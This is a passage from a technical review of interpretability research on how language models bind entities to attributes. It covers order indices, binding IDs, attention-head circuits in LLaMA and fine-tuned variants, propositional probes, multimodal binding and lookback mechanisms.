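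The paper prints the answers for three lists. Where an answer differs from the object that the number of steps predicts, the predicted object is in brackets.

| Steps | List beginning with coffee | List beginning with letter | List beginning with cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stone | boot | ice |
| 2 | map | fan | ring |
| 3 | map (coat) | crown | ring (plane) |
| 4 | string | guitar | clock |
| 5 | watch | watch (bag) | paper |
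| 6 | meat | watch | engine |

Fifteen of the 18 answers are as predicted, and the other three are off by one place. Dai and colleagues' explanation is that each order index covers a range on the line, so a fixed step sometimes falls short of the next range or overshoots it. Answers across the full set of lists followed the same pattern. After three steps, for example, the most common answer was the object three places down the list. Five other tasks, about people who sell, apply, move, bring or push things, gave similar results.

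The experimenters chose the step size, which can explain why one step lands on the next object but not, by itself, why six equal steps go through the list in order. They also tried a version without a step size, in which they averaged the difference between the first box and a later one, kept only the part within the two components, and added it with a scale of 1.25. This mean intervention, confined to two dimensions, moved the answers in much the same way.

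The order index takes up more than one dimension, though. In LLaMA-13b, the three IDs that Feng and Steinhardt mapped formed a triangle rather than a line. In Qwen2.5-7B, Zhou found that the states for four facts form a tetrahedron, which requires three dimensions. Dai and colleagues' first component seems to be a useful summary of this shape.

### From Llama to Qwen

| Model | Layer | Step size $v$ | Scale $\alpha$ | Tasks with interventions |
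|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 8 | 2.5 | 3.0 | Boxes and five others |
| Llama3-8B | 10 | 0.65 | 2.0 | Boxes and five others |
| Qwen1.5-7B | not given | not given | not given | Boxes |
| Pythia-6.9B | not given | not given | not given | Boxes |

Dai and colleagues chose the layer with the largest effect on separate data and set the step and scale for each model, so the settings don't show which family relies more on order. They report the Qwen and Pythia results only as charts in an appendix, with the remark that the pattern is similar. A fine-tuned Llama model behaved similarly too. The Qwen1.5 results are evidence that the model has an order direction that affects its answers in one task, but the paper doesn't report any of the controls described below for that model.

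Zhou tested newer models more thoroughly, using lists of two facts. Switching the question from the person in the first fact to the person in the second changed the activation at the last token. Zhou estimated the direction of this change from one set of names and found almost the same direction for new names. The average cosine between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.93 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.88 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.92 in Llama-3.1-8B. When Zhou reversed the order of the facts, the direction almost reversed too, with cosines of −0.93, −0.82 and −0.85. If the activation encoded which person the question was about, reordering the facts should have made little difference.

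Qwen, Llama and Gemma seem to start from the name in the question and convert it into an order index. Zhou put the same names and foods in every possible position in lists of four facts, then measured what accounted for the variation in activations between questions. After the first block, the person named in the question accounted for 93% to 99% of the variation. At the later blocks where Zhou intervened, the person accounted for almost none of it, while the order index accounted for 64% in Qwen, 44% in Llama and 22% in Gemma. Gemma's figure may be low partly because of the choice of block, since the requested food already accounted for 43% there, which suggests that retrieval was under way.

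### Order is not token position

The second pair in a list also comes later in the text than the first, so a direction that seems to encode order could instead encode token position. Dai and colleagues ran three controls for this.

In the first, they put filler such as "I will find out that" in front of the list, which moves every pair later by the same number of tokens without changing their order. The first component correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with the filler's length. This rules out the possibility that the component encodes absolute position, but it could still encode distance from the start of the list, which the filler doesn't change.

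Their second control gave boxes with different order indices the same token position by repeating a dummy sentence, such as "the PC is in Box Z", before the pair of interest. This assumes that a repeated pair does not increase the order index. The boxes still lined up by order index.

The third control is the most convincing, because it involves an intervention and changes the spacing within the list. It inserts a long run of "ah, ah, ..." between the first pair and the second. Steps along the component still worked about as well as before. If one step meant "look a few tokens further on", the model would have looked at an "ah" and should no longer have answered with the second object.

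These interventions were on Llama2-7B. For Qwen2.5-7B, Zhou inserted filler so that selecting by order and selecting by token distance would give different facts, then added the vector that should select a particular fact. The model chose the fact with the right order over the fact at the right distance by 72 percentage points. The margins in Gemma and Llama were smaller.

A model's binding can be position-independent, as Feng and Steinhardt reported, and still use the "positional" mechanism that later papers describe. Feng and Steinhardt's position test moves tokens only after the model has processed them, which leaves any order index intact. To change the order index, one has to rearrange the sentences before the model processes them, as Zhou did.

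### What the index counts

In most of these lists, the second fact is also about the second name. To separate the order of the facts from the order of the names, Zhou used lists such as "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Carol is the third name but appears in the second fact. When the question was about someone like Carol, the activation was closer to the typical state for the fact's order than to the typical state for the name's order in 99.2% of cases in Qwen and 96.2% in both Gemma and Llama.

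The interventions also suggest that the index counts facts, not names. If it does, a vector that moves from the second fact to another one should work for Carol, and a vector that moves from the third should not. Vectors chosen by the order of the facts gave the intended answer in 65.3% of cases in Qwen, 34.0% in Gemma and 12.1% in Llama, while vectors chosen by the order of the names never did. A count of facts is a better candidate for a binding ID than a count of names, since a binding ID belongs to a pair.

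If the order index is the shared tag, a box and its object should also have similar values on the order component. Dai and colleagues found that they do, and that these values are more similar than those of boxes and objects that don't belong together. A single component is enough to recover the order only in simple lists. In a short 2025 version of the paper, they needed more than 20 components to recover the order of several objects in the same box.

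But the order values still match when the text doesn't link the box to the object. Dai and colleagues rewrote the lists so that the text mentions an apple in one place and Box E "somewhere else", and describes the bell and Box F as scattered around. The correlation between the order values of the objects and the boxes fell only slightly. They conclude that the component mainly encodes order and contains little information about the relation between object and box.

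This is a problem for the idea that binding relies only on the order index. Matching by order works for "The apple is in Box E, the bell is in Box F". But if the model used only the order index, it should also output that Box E contains the apple after reading the scattered version, where nobody has put the apple in a box. Dai and colleagues report the correlations for that text but not the model's answers, so it is unclear whether models make this mistake. Models could use something else in the activations to determine whether a relation exists.

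Zhou's results suggest that the facts do matter. Zhou estimated directions from a bare list of names and compared them with directions of equal length from the full facts. The directions from the facts gave the intended answer in 71.3% of cases in Qwen, 41.7% in Gemma and 10.3% in Llama, while the directions from the names alone gave it in at most 3.9%. This doesn't contradict the result with the scattered objects, because that text still mentions both members of each pair. A more direct test would be to estimate the order direction from the scattered text and use it to steer answers about ordinary lists.

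### Can steering along a subspace mislead?

A more general objection to experiments of this kind comes from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), which showed that changing an activation along a chosen direction can produce the expected answer through a route the model doesn't normally use.

Their simplest example is a network that copies a number $x$. Its three hidden units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and it computes its output by multiplying them by 0, 2 and 1 and adding the results. Only the third unit carries $x$ to the output. The first varies with the input but is multiplied by 0, and the second would affect the output if it weren't always zero.

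We can make the network output 5 on the input 1 by replacing the part of the activation along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ with the corresponding part from a run on 5. The hidden values change from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The intervention works even though this direction doesn't include the third unit, because it uses the variation in the first unit to switch on the second, which is normally dormant.

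Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, on the task with John and Mary. They looked for a direction that encodes which of the two names came first, which is a kind of order index. In an MLP layer, exchanging the best direction they found reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%, and replacing the layer's entire activation did not reduce the preference at all. Exchanging a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average, and still reduced it by 127.5% after a similar removal.

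Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the term "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They pointed out that the removal test also rules out directions that everyone accepts. In the copying network, the third unit is plainly the right one, but removing the part of its direction that cannot affect the output lowers the intervention's result from 5 to 1.8. They also noted that the direction in the MLP layer changed GPT-2's actual answer in only about 4% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They think researchers should estimate a direction from many examples and test it on new ones.

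The two sides disagree more about what to call the data than about the data itself. When Wu and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment, they too found a good direction in the residual stream and almost nothing in the MLP layer.

The case for the order direction is fairly strong on this point. Dai and colleagues edited the model's hidden state, which is the kind of location Makelov and colleagues recommend. They also found the direction with PCA, without searching for one that changes the answer. PCA picks out directions with high variation, so it is unlikely to return a dormant direction, which hardly varies. In the copying network, PCA would return $(1,0,1)/\sqrt{2}$, and exchanging values along that direction gives exactly the hidden values the network has when its input is 5.

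The weak point is the step size. Scaling the edit by three could push the activation to values the model never produces, which could switch on a dormant route. The version that adds average differences is less prone to this because it scales by only 1.25.

Zhou ran a test that avoids the problem almost entirely by replacing the whole activation at the last token rather than editing one direction. The replacement came from a different list, in which the model had answered a question about another position. If that question was about the third fact, the model should now give the third food in its own list. It gave the intended answer in 80.9% of cases in Qwen, 72.0% in Gemma and 51.3% in Llama. When the activation came from a question about the same position as the original question, those answers appeared in only 1.7%, 13.9% and 6.1% of cases. The model computes the inserted activation itself,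 so it isn't an artificial mixture of directions. The names and foods were also new, which meets Wu and colleagues' demand for separate test examples.

### The tags in the passage

All of this evidence concerns the question in the prompt. Dai and colleagues say they did not analyze the activations in the list, so they cannot explain how the model encodes order there. Li and Webb also swapped binding IDs at the query token in their small networks. These results don't show whether the tags in the passage encode order, because a model could work out that a question is about the first pair without having used order to label that pair when it read the passage.

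The lists of boxes are also not ideal for studying the passage. The object comes before the box, so the activation at the box label could store the object directly. Lists with the box first would give a cleaner test, because the activation at the label could then serve only as an address for the object. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* also describes this role.

The best evidence about the passage comes from Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They studied attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B on lists of nine objects in boxes, with questions such as "Which box is the jam in?". The box is now the attribute, because it is the answer. For each head, they took the query $q$ at the end of the prompt and the key $k$ at each box label, and computed

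$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[qk^\top \mid \text{same order}] - \mathbb{E}[qk^\top \mid \text{different order}]$$

The first average covers boxes whose order matches that of the object in the question, and the second covers the other boxes. Taking the difference cancels whatever contributes equally to both, which isolates the part of the query and key that matches by order. This part usually had only two or three dimensions.

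Lee and colleagues then exchanged these few dimensions between the key of the correct box and the key of another box. Some of the head's attention moved to the other box, whereas exchanging random dimensions had almost no effect. So the box labels in the passage carry an order index, and these heads use it. Exchanging a separate set of about ten dimensions, which reflects the identity of the queried object, also moved some of the attention. Exchanging both sets moved most of it, so the order index is only part of what these heads match on.

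Lee and colleagues applied the same method to Qwen3-4B but show the results only as charts in an appendix, and they measured the effect of their interventions on attention rather than on the model's answers. The corresponding test of binding in Qwen would swap the order dimensions of two boxes in the passage, leave the question unchanged, and check which box the model names.

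## Does further training change how a model binds?

Developers usually train a language model on general text first, which produces a *base model*, and then *fine-tune* it on something narrower, such as instructions, conversations, arithmetic or images. Experiments on binding have used both kinds of model, so a difference between a base Llama and a chat version of Qwen could come from fine-tuning rather than from the model family.

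Fine-tuning on text changed binding very little in the LLaMA models that researchers have compared most closely. Largely the same attention heads performed the same functions, somewhat better than before. Training on images may change binding more, and the evidence for that comes partly from Qwen.

### Seventy-two heads in LLaMA-7B

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, compared LLaMA-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on conversations that users had shared. Goat-7B was fine-tuned on arithmetic problems using LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. FLoat-7B was fine-tuned on the same problems with all its weights free to change.

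The models did the box task that Dai and colleagues later used, in which a model completes a sentence such as "Box F contains the" after a list that includes "The apple is in Box F". Guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time. LLaMA-7B was right 66% of the time and Vicuna 67%. The two models trained further on arithmetic both reached 82%, although that training had nothing to do with boxes. They could have learned a new way of finding the object or improved at the old one.

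To find the circuit in LLaMA-7B, Prakash and colleagues used *path patching*, which replaces only the signal that one component sends to another, not a whole activation. For each list they prepared a second one with different objects, labels and question, and scored each path by

$$\frac{p_{\text{patch}} - p_{\text{org}}}{p_{\text{org}}}$$

where $p_{\text{org}}$ is the normal probability of the right object and $p_{\text{patch}}$ is its probability when the path carries the signal from the second list. A strongly negative score means that the path matters. They began with the heads that affect the output directly, then looked for the heads that feed those, and continued backward. This gave four groups, listed here in the order in which information flows through them.

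| Group | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure Readers | 5 | The box label in the list | Collect information about the surrounding clause |
| Position Detectors | 20 | The box label in the question | Work out the pair's place in the list |
| Position Transmitters | 7 | The last token | Bring that place to the last token |
| Value Fetchers | 40 | The last token | Attend to the object at that place and copy it |

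The circuit contains 67 different heads of the model's 1,024. The total of 72 is higher because it counts a head once for every group it belongs to. One head in layer 11, for example, is in three groups.

Path patching ranks the heads but doesn't set a cutoff. Prakash and colleagues kept the top 90, then dropped those that added less than 1% to the circuit's performance. They tested the remaining 72 by replacing the output of all heads outside the circuit with their averages, while leaving all the MLPs in place. Accuracy stayed at 66%. The circuit is still incomplete. Without the 40 Value Fetchers, the full model gets 19% of the answers right and the circuit gets none, so other heads can evidently do some of the fetching.

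The Value Fetchers attend to "apple" itself, which fits the binding-ID account. The model could instead have stored "apple" at the label "F" and read it from there.

### What the heads carry

Path patching shows which heads matter but not what information they pass on, so Prakash and colleagues used *component masking* to find out. Suppose the model reads that a book, a cup and a computer are in Boxes A, B and C, and is asked what Box C contains. In a second run, it reads that a document, a pot and a cross are in Boxes X, Y and Z, and is asked what Box X contains. The experimenter copies the outputs of some heads from the first run into the second. If those heads carry the object itself, the model should now answer "computer". If they carry the object's position in the list, it should answer "cross", the third object in the second list.

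The method trains a mask to choose which heads to copy, instead of trying every combination. The training raises the score of the intended answer and penalizes each additional head. All 40 Value Fetchers carried the object, while five of the seven Position Transmitters and 14 of the 20 Position Detectors carried the object's position. The Structure Readers matched neither description, nor a third in which heads carry the box label, so their name is based only on where they attend.

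"Place" could mean token position or order index. Prakash and colleagues tested which by rewording the list from which they copied the Position Transmitters' outputs.

| Change to the list | Rate of intended answers |
|---|---|
| Extra words between object and box | 0.38 |
| Unrelated text at the start | 0.35 |
| An extra pair at the start, not counted in the target | 0.25 |
| The queried object "is not in" its box | 0.18 |
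| The queried pair names the box before the object | 0.16 |
| Control: the next object along as the target | 0.16 |

Adding words moves every later token, yet the heads still pointed to the right place much more often than in the control. Adding a pair disrupted them more, as expected if the model counts pairs. So these heads seem to carry an order index, though even the best rates are low. The drop for "is not in" suggests that the index depends partly on what the sentence asserts. The experiments with scattered objects and boxes, which measured only correlations, did not settle this.

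### The same heads in the tuned models

Prakash and colleagues then tested whether the 72 heads they had found in LLaMA-7B also work in models fine-tuned from it. They kept those heads and replaced the outputs of all the others with their averages. They also repeated the search in Goat and FLoat, found a circuit of 175 heads in each, and tested both circuits in all four models.

| Model | Whole model | LLaMA's 72 heads | Share recovered | Goat's 175 heads | FLoat's 175 heads |
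|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Random sets of 72 heads scored almost zero in every model. In Goat, LLaMA's heads alone scored 0.73, higher than the full LLaMA-7B model, so arithmetic training must have improved what these heads do or the signals they receive. When Prakash and colleagues repeated the copying experiments in each model, the heads kept the same roles, with the Value Fetchers carrying the object and the two middle groups carrying its position.

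The larger circuits are harder to interpret. Prakash and colleagues describe them as roughly containing the LLaMA circuit and conclude that fine-tuning added components. But each shares only 54 of the LLaMA circuit's 72 entries, and its Value Fetcher group lacks 13 of LLaMA's 40. The search in the arithmetic models also began with 200 candidates instead of 90, which makes a larger circuit likely regardless of what the training did. And Goat's heads raise LLaMA-7B to 0.77, so most of the "added" heads may have been useful before the arithmetic training. Prakash and colleagues suspect that LLaMA-7B has other heads that work against the right answer, and that averaging them out helps. Overall, there is much better evidence that fine-tuning improved existing heads than that it added new ones to the circuit.

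To find out which step had improved, they ran LLaMA-7B and a tuned model, Goat or FLoat, on the same list, then copied the outputs of some heads from the tuned model into LLaMA-7B. Copying the Value Fetchers' outputs raised its accuracy to that of the tuned models, but this is weak evidence because those outputs already contain the answer. Copying the Position Transmitters' outputs also raised accuracy substantially. This result is more informative because those outputs carry only the pair's place, and LLaMA-7B still has to fetch the object with its own heads. The tuned models therefore produce a better record of the pair's place, in a form that the base model can use.

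### Is the order index stronger in FLoat?

FLoat-7B also appears in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*. Dai and colleagues moved an activation along the direction that encodes order, and the model's answers shifted to later objects in the list, much as they had in Llama2-7B. The effect on the *logits* (the output scores that the model converts into probabilities) looked about twice as large. The fifth object's logit rose by up to about 10 in FLoat-7B and about 5 in Llama2-7B. They suggest that fine-tuning made the model more sensitive to order, which might explain why it is better at the task.

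The settings differed too much for that comparison. In FLoat the scale $\alpha$ was 5.0 and the step $v$ was 2.55, so each step added $5.0 \times 2.55 = 12.75$ to the coordinate, 1.7 times the 7.5 added in Llama2-7B. If the effect grows in proportion to the amount added, this accounts for most of the difference. The edits were also in different layers (10 and 8), where adding the same amount may have a different effect.

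A more basic problem is that FLoat-7B was fine-tuned from the first LLaMA-7B, not Llama2-7B. Even with identical settings, the comparison would mix the effect of arithmetic training with the difference between two generations of Llama. The experiment shows that the order direction still affects the answers after fine-tuning. One could test whether fine-tuning strengthened this effect by applying the same edit at the same layer to LLaMA-7B and FLoat-7B.

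### Reading the bindings in an instruction-tuned model

The box experiments trace a pair's position from the question to the answer. Feng and colleagues instead studied the names and attributes in the passage, using the instruction-tuned Tulu-2-13b. To read statements such as "Carol lives in Italy" directly from the activations, they needed a way to tell whether two words carry the same tag.

The earlier mean interventions couldn't provide this. They measure how the tags of two names differ and how the tags of two countries differ, but not how a name's tag relates to a country's. Feng and colleagues assumed that there is a matrix $H$ for which

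$$b_E(j)^\top H\, b_A(k)$$

is large when $j = k$ and small otherwise. To find it, they took passages with two people and two countries and erased the tags. They added half of the difference $\Delta_E$ to the first name and subtracted half from the second, so that both names ended up at the midpoint, and they did the same for the countries. The model then had to guess.

Next they pushed the names apart again, adding a vector $x$ to one and subtracting it from the other, and pushed the countries apart by a vector $y$. Let $F(x,y)$ be the average probability of the right country. If tags had only one dimension, $F$ would be about $0.5 + hxy$ for small pushes. Moving only the names changes nothing, because the countries still have identical tags. Moving both restores the binding, and $h$ measures how well the two directions match. With many dimensions, the matrix of second derivatives

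$$H = \nabla_x \nabla_y F(x,y)$$

plays the role of $h$. (Such a matrix is called a *Hessian*.) Feng and colleagues kept its 50 strongest directions out of 5,120 and called them the *binding subspace*.

Exchanging the activations of two names within this subspace switched their countries. The exchange also worked in passages with three people, although the Hessian method had used only passages with two. A subspace trained by gradient descent to switch the first two names failed to switch the second and third. This is good reason to think the Hessian method found a structure the model uses generally. The method was less successful at measuring similarity, since it didn't clearly separate the second person's tag from the third's.

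*Propositional probes* combine the subspace with simple classifiers that recognize names, countries, foods and occupations. For each attribute, the probe picks the name with the most similar tag. Feng and colleagues tested the probes on passages with six facts about two people, first in fixed sentences, then rewritten by another model as short stories, and finally translated into Spanish. They also fine-tuned a copy of Tulu to give wrong answers to questions about the Spanish stories.

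| Passages | All six facts right, by asking | All six right, by probe | Overlap, by asking | Overlap, by probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentences | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Spanish stories, copy tuned to answer wrongly | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The overlap is the number of correct facts in the output divided by the number of distinct facts in the output and the truth combined. When 50 random directions replaced the binding subspace, the overlap on the fixed sentences fell to 0.33. An output with every word recognized but half the attributes given to the wrong person gets this score, because three of the nine distinct facts are correct.

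Much of the decline on the stories comes from errors in recognizing words rather than in binding them. In Spanish, the classifier for foods found the right set in only 58% of passages. If the four classifiers' errors were independent, all four would be right in about 35% of passages. Even with perfect binding, the probe would then score at most about 0.35, compared with the 0.26 it reached.

The most informative result on fine-tuning is in the last row of the table, where the tuned copy never answered correctly but the overlap between the probe's output and the truth fell only from 0.78 to 0.68. Fine-tuning can therefore change a model's answers about a passage while leaving most of its record of the passage intact. There was some damage, though, as the share of passages with all six facts right fell from 0.26 to 0.09.

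Feng and colleagues did not run the same test on the base Llama 2, so they can't say whether instruction tuning changed the subspace. Feng and Steinhardt also found direct binding in Tulu-13b on multiple-choice questions, so the result doesn't mean that Tulu models always use matching tags.

The tags can also be wrong. When a passage gave a person a gender at odds with the stereotype for their job, the probe was more accurate than asking the model, but it was still biased. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) repeated this comparison on Tulu-2-13b with the same templates, and the Hessian method again did better than asking the model. Feng and colleagues also found that the subspace partly reflects the order of names and attributes. The probe still worked when long phrases separated a name from its country, but it did poorly when the passage nested one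 pair inside another. Unusual orders also made the model's own answers less reliable.

### Binding IDs between pictures and text

Saravanan and colleagues adapted the 2023 tests to LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a model that splits an image into a grid of patches and processes each patch much like a text token. A typical image shows a green sphere and a red cube, with the text "The green object contains item P. The red object contains item I." The model must then answer which item the sphere contains. The text doesn't mention a sphere, so the model has to use the image to connect the sphere to the green object.

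They first replaced the activations at the sphere's patches with activations from a differently colored cone in another image. Questions about the new object then gave the first item an average log probability of −9.41 and the second −13.23. The averages for the original object were −9.29 and −13.59, so the model linked the new object to the first item almost as strongly as it had linked the original. It made little difference that the cone's color no longer matched the text. Changing the apparent positions of the objects, colors or items didn't change which item scored higher.

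The mean interventions worked about as well as in LLaMA-30b.

| Tags exchanged | Accuracy, first object | Accuracy, second object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Objects in the image | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Items in the text | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Colors in the text | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Objects and items | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Random vectors of the same length had no effect. If this account is right, exchanging the colors' tags should not matter, because the question links an object directly to an item.

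As in the 2023 tests, the accuracy compares only the candidates in the passage, and here even the right item has a log probability of −9.29, or about one in 10,000. The objects were also in the same two places in every image, so the tag could record location. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) supports that reading, because it found that models of this type use locations in the image as an index that doesn't depend on what is there.

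Chakraborty and colleagues report that the language model inside LLaVA-OneVision is Qwen2. The exchange of the items' tags, which belong to ordinary text tokens, is therefore the best evidence so far that a Qwen model can use binding IDs in the 2023 sense. It is still uncertain whether Qwen2 already bound this way before it learned to process images. Running the original text-only tests on both Qwen2 and LLaVA-OneVision would settle this.

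### Training on images can change the mechanism

Some evidence suggests that further training can change how a model binds. *Seeing to Generalize* compared three Qwen models with their image-processing versions on text-only lists. It measured the ratio of each model's reliance on the queried entity's identity (the *lexical* mechanism) to its reliance on the order index (the *positional* mechanism) when finding an attribute. The ratio rose from 1.38 in Qwen2 to 1.50 in its image version, from 1.22 to 1.28 for Qwen2.5, and from 1.82 to 2.46 for Qwen3. The image versions were also better at finding facts in long lists. On one text-only task, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.0%, against 62.6% for Qwen3-8B.

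The first two of these three increases are small, and the paper gives no error margins for any of them. The released models may also differ in more than their training on images. The authors therefore trained small networks on lists of up to eight colored shapes. Networks trained only on text relied almost entirely on order, and their accuracy on longer lists was 37.2%. After training on images and then on text again, the networks relied mainly on identity, and their accuracy rose to 69.5%.

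That gap exaggerates the effect of the images. According to the paper's appendix, the image networks were first trained on text with meaningless tokens between the pairs, which alone raised accuracy to 57.5%. They were also trained to match colors to shapes directly in text, which could itself have made them more likely to look things up by identity. Still, the network trained only with meaningless tokens continued to rely mainly on order. Something in the later training replaced that mechanism with another, which did not happen in Vicuna, Goat or FLoat.

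### From variants to families

Vicuna, Goat and FLoat all started from the weights of LLaMA-7B, so it isn't surprising that the same heads perform the same functions in all four models. The four therefore count as roughly one observation of whether different model families bind alike. Nobody could repeat the experiment directly between LLaMA and Gemma, because a head in one, such as the third in layer 10, has no counterpart in the other.

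The small networks in *Seeing to Generalize* developed different circuits even though they had the same design and learned the same task. They started from different random weights and used different image encoders. Some used color as the key for finding the item, and others used shape. Both circuits match by identity, so at a coarser level they are the same mechanism. Two companies' models differ in much more than their starting weights, so their circuits may also diverge.

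The variants do justify applying a result from a base model to a version lightly fine-tuned on text, at least provisionally. They also give a sense of how large a difference between families has to be to be meaningful. In the Qwen comparison, the ratio of the lexical to the positional mechanism differs by 0.64 between Qwen3 and its image version, and by at most 0.60 between any two of the text-only generations. A gap of that size between a tuned Qwen and a base Gemma could come entirely from the tuning.

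## How does a model fetch the bound attribute?

The binding-ID account doesn't specify how the network finds the attribute that has the same ID as the entity in a question. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) propose that Llama-3-70B-Instruct first uses attention to retrieve the order index of the right attribute, then uses attention again to retrieve the word itself from that index. They call each retrieval a *lookback* and report the same mechanism in one Qwen model.

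### Pointers, addresses and payloads

A lookback connects a later token, where the model needs some information, to an earlier token that holds this information, called the *payload*. The earlier token also holds an *address*, and the later token holds a *pointer*. The model makes the address and the pointer by copying the same source information, such as "second character", to both tokens.

An attention head then compares a query computed from the pointer with a key computed from the address. If they match, the head attends to the earlier token and adds the payload to the later one. The two copies, pointer and address, don't have to be identical vectors, because the head's weights can turn different vectors into a matching query and key.

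This arrangement makes sense for a model that processes a story before the question. At that point nothing indicates which detail will be needed, so the model labels each detail and fetches one later.

### One story, word by word

Prakash and colleagues built a dataset called CausalToM ("ToM" stands for "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others believe). In each story, two characters each fill an object with something. The content is the object's *state*, which serves as the attribute. The stories draw on 103 names, 21 objects and 23 states.

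In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The prompt includes the question "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" and ends with "Answer:". Under the instructions, the model should answer "unknown" if the character has no belief about the object. Neither character sees what the other does, so if the question were about Bob and the cup, the right answer would be "unknown". The model therefore has to match both the character and the object.

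On the lookback account, the words of the story come to hold the following order indices.

| Word | Order indices |
|---|---|
| Bob | first character |
| bottle | first object |
| beer | first character, first object, first state |
| Carla | second character |
| cup | second object |
| coffee | second character, second object, second state |

The model then answers the question in four steps.

1. "Carla" and "cup" in the question pick up the indices of their earlier mentions.
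2. The model copies both indices to the final token, the colon after "Answer", where they form a pointer.
3. In the *binding lookback*, this pointer matches the address at "coffee", which consists of the same two indices. The payload is the index "second state".
4. In the *answer lookback*, "second state" becomes the pointer. It matches the same index at "coffee", and this time the payload is the word "coffee".

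If the question is about Bob and the cup, the pointer combines "first character" with "second object". No word in the story has that address, so the model answers "unknown".

Both lookbacks go to the same word, "coffee", but experiments suggest that they are separate steps. In some layers, the final token holds the index but not yet the word.

### The evidence at the final token

All the tests copy activations from one story into another, usually one layer at a time, and count how often the model gives the answer the account predicts. Prakash and colleagues used 80 pairs of stories per test and left out stories the model had answered wrongly.

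To test the answer lookback, they paired the story above with one in which Carla fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with water. The question is the same, but Carla and the cup now come first. They copied the activation at the final token from this story into the original. If the activation carries the word, the model should answer "tea". If it carries the index "first state", the model should answer "beer", which is the wrong answer for the original story and doesn't appear in the other.

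The answer was almost always "beer" between layers 34 and 52 of the model's 80, and almost always "tea" after layer 56. So the model seems to turn the index into the word between layers 52 and 56. This is the most convincing of the tests because it is hard to think of another explanation for an answer that is right in neither story.

Prakash and colleagues point out that the Value Fetchers in the 2024 study of LLaMA-7B already did something similar to the answer lookback. The binding lookback is the newer part of the account.

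### The evidence inside the story

To test the binding lookback, they paired the original story with a version that has the same events in reverse order. They replaced the activations at "beer" and "coffee" with those at the same words in the reversed story, so each word kept its identity but took on the other's order indices. Carla's pointer should now lead to "beer".

Feng and Steinhardt made nearly the same exchange when they swapped the binding vectors of two countries, but they did it by adding an average difference. Here, every activation comes from a real run of the model. This exchange worked best between layers 33 and 38. It did nothing in early layers, presumably because the state words didn't hold the indices yet.

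The upper limit is harder to explain. The answer lookback also relies on an index stored at "beer" and "coffee", so the exchange should keep working until about layer 52. Perhaps neighboring tokens hold copies of the index by then, and the exchange doesn't change those copies. Prakash and colleagues don't discuss this.

They also tested whether the pointer and the address come from the same source. They changed the activations at the names and objects so that "Carla" and "cup" carried the index "first", and held the state words "beer" and "coffee" fixed. The question then picked up "first" while "coffee" still held "second", and the model answered "beer" when the change was made between layers 20 and 34. When they let the state words update as well, the pointer and the address changed together and still matched, so the answer should have stayed "coffee". The change had little effect in that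 case, as expected.

Feng and Steinhardt could not have seen this copying because they always held the rest of the passage fixed. The comparison of the two versions is good evidence that the state word gets its tag from the entity's tag.

Other tests started from questions whose answer was "unknown". Changing only the character's index or only the object's index in the question changed the answer to one of the drinks, so the model evidently uses both indices.

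### How small are the subspaces?

Prakash and colleagues also looked for a small part of each activation that would do the same work. They collected activations from 500 samples, computed the main directions along which these vary, and trained a mask to choose among them, much as the LLaMA-7B study had chosen among attention heads. If $P$ projects onto the chosen directions, the new activation is

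$$h_{\text{new}} = P h_c + (I-P) h_o$$

where $h_o$ comes from the original story and $h_c$ from the other one.

| Information | Activations changed | Layers where it worked best | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address and payload of the binding lookback | State words | 33–38 | 14 |
| Source indices | Names and objects | 20–34 | 167 |
| Pointer of the answer lookback | Final token | 34–52 | 20 |
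| Payload of the answer lookback | Final token | After 56 | 33 |

The layers refer to exchanges of whole activations. The first two sizes come from an early draft by Prakash and colleagues. That draft gives the two sizes for the final token as 9 and 30 instead of 20 and 33. The exact sizes depend on how strongly the training penalizes extra directions, so they shouldn't be taken as the true size of a tag.

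All four are small compared with the 8,192 dimensions of the residual stream. But with 500 samples, the mask can select from at most 500 directions, and 167 is a third of that maximum. Since each story has only two events, a single direction could in principle separate "first" from "second". Lee and colleagues needed only two or three dimensions for the order index in individual heads of Llama-3.1-8B, with nine boxes. So the masks probably capture more than the index.

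The evidence about attention is less direct than the evidence about where the information is. Prakash and colleagues infer both lookbacks mainly from the layers at which exchanges start and stop working. They also measured how strongly each head's query weights read from the pointer subspace and its value weights from the payload subspace. The heads that read most strongly were in later layers, as the account predicts. But this is a correlation, and they did not switch those heads off to see whether the answer lookback fails. Lee and colleagues tested this kind of matching more directly by exchanging order dimensions in the keys, which moved attention.

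### When one character can see another

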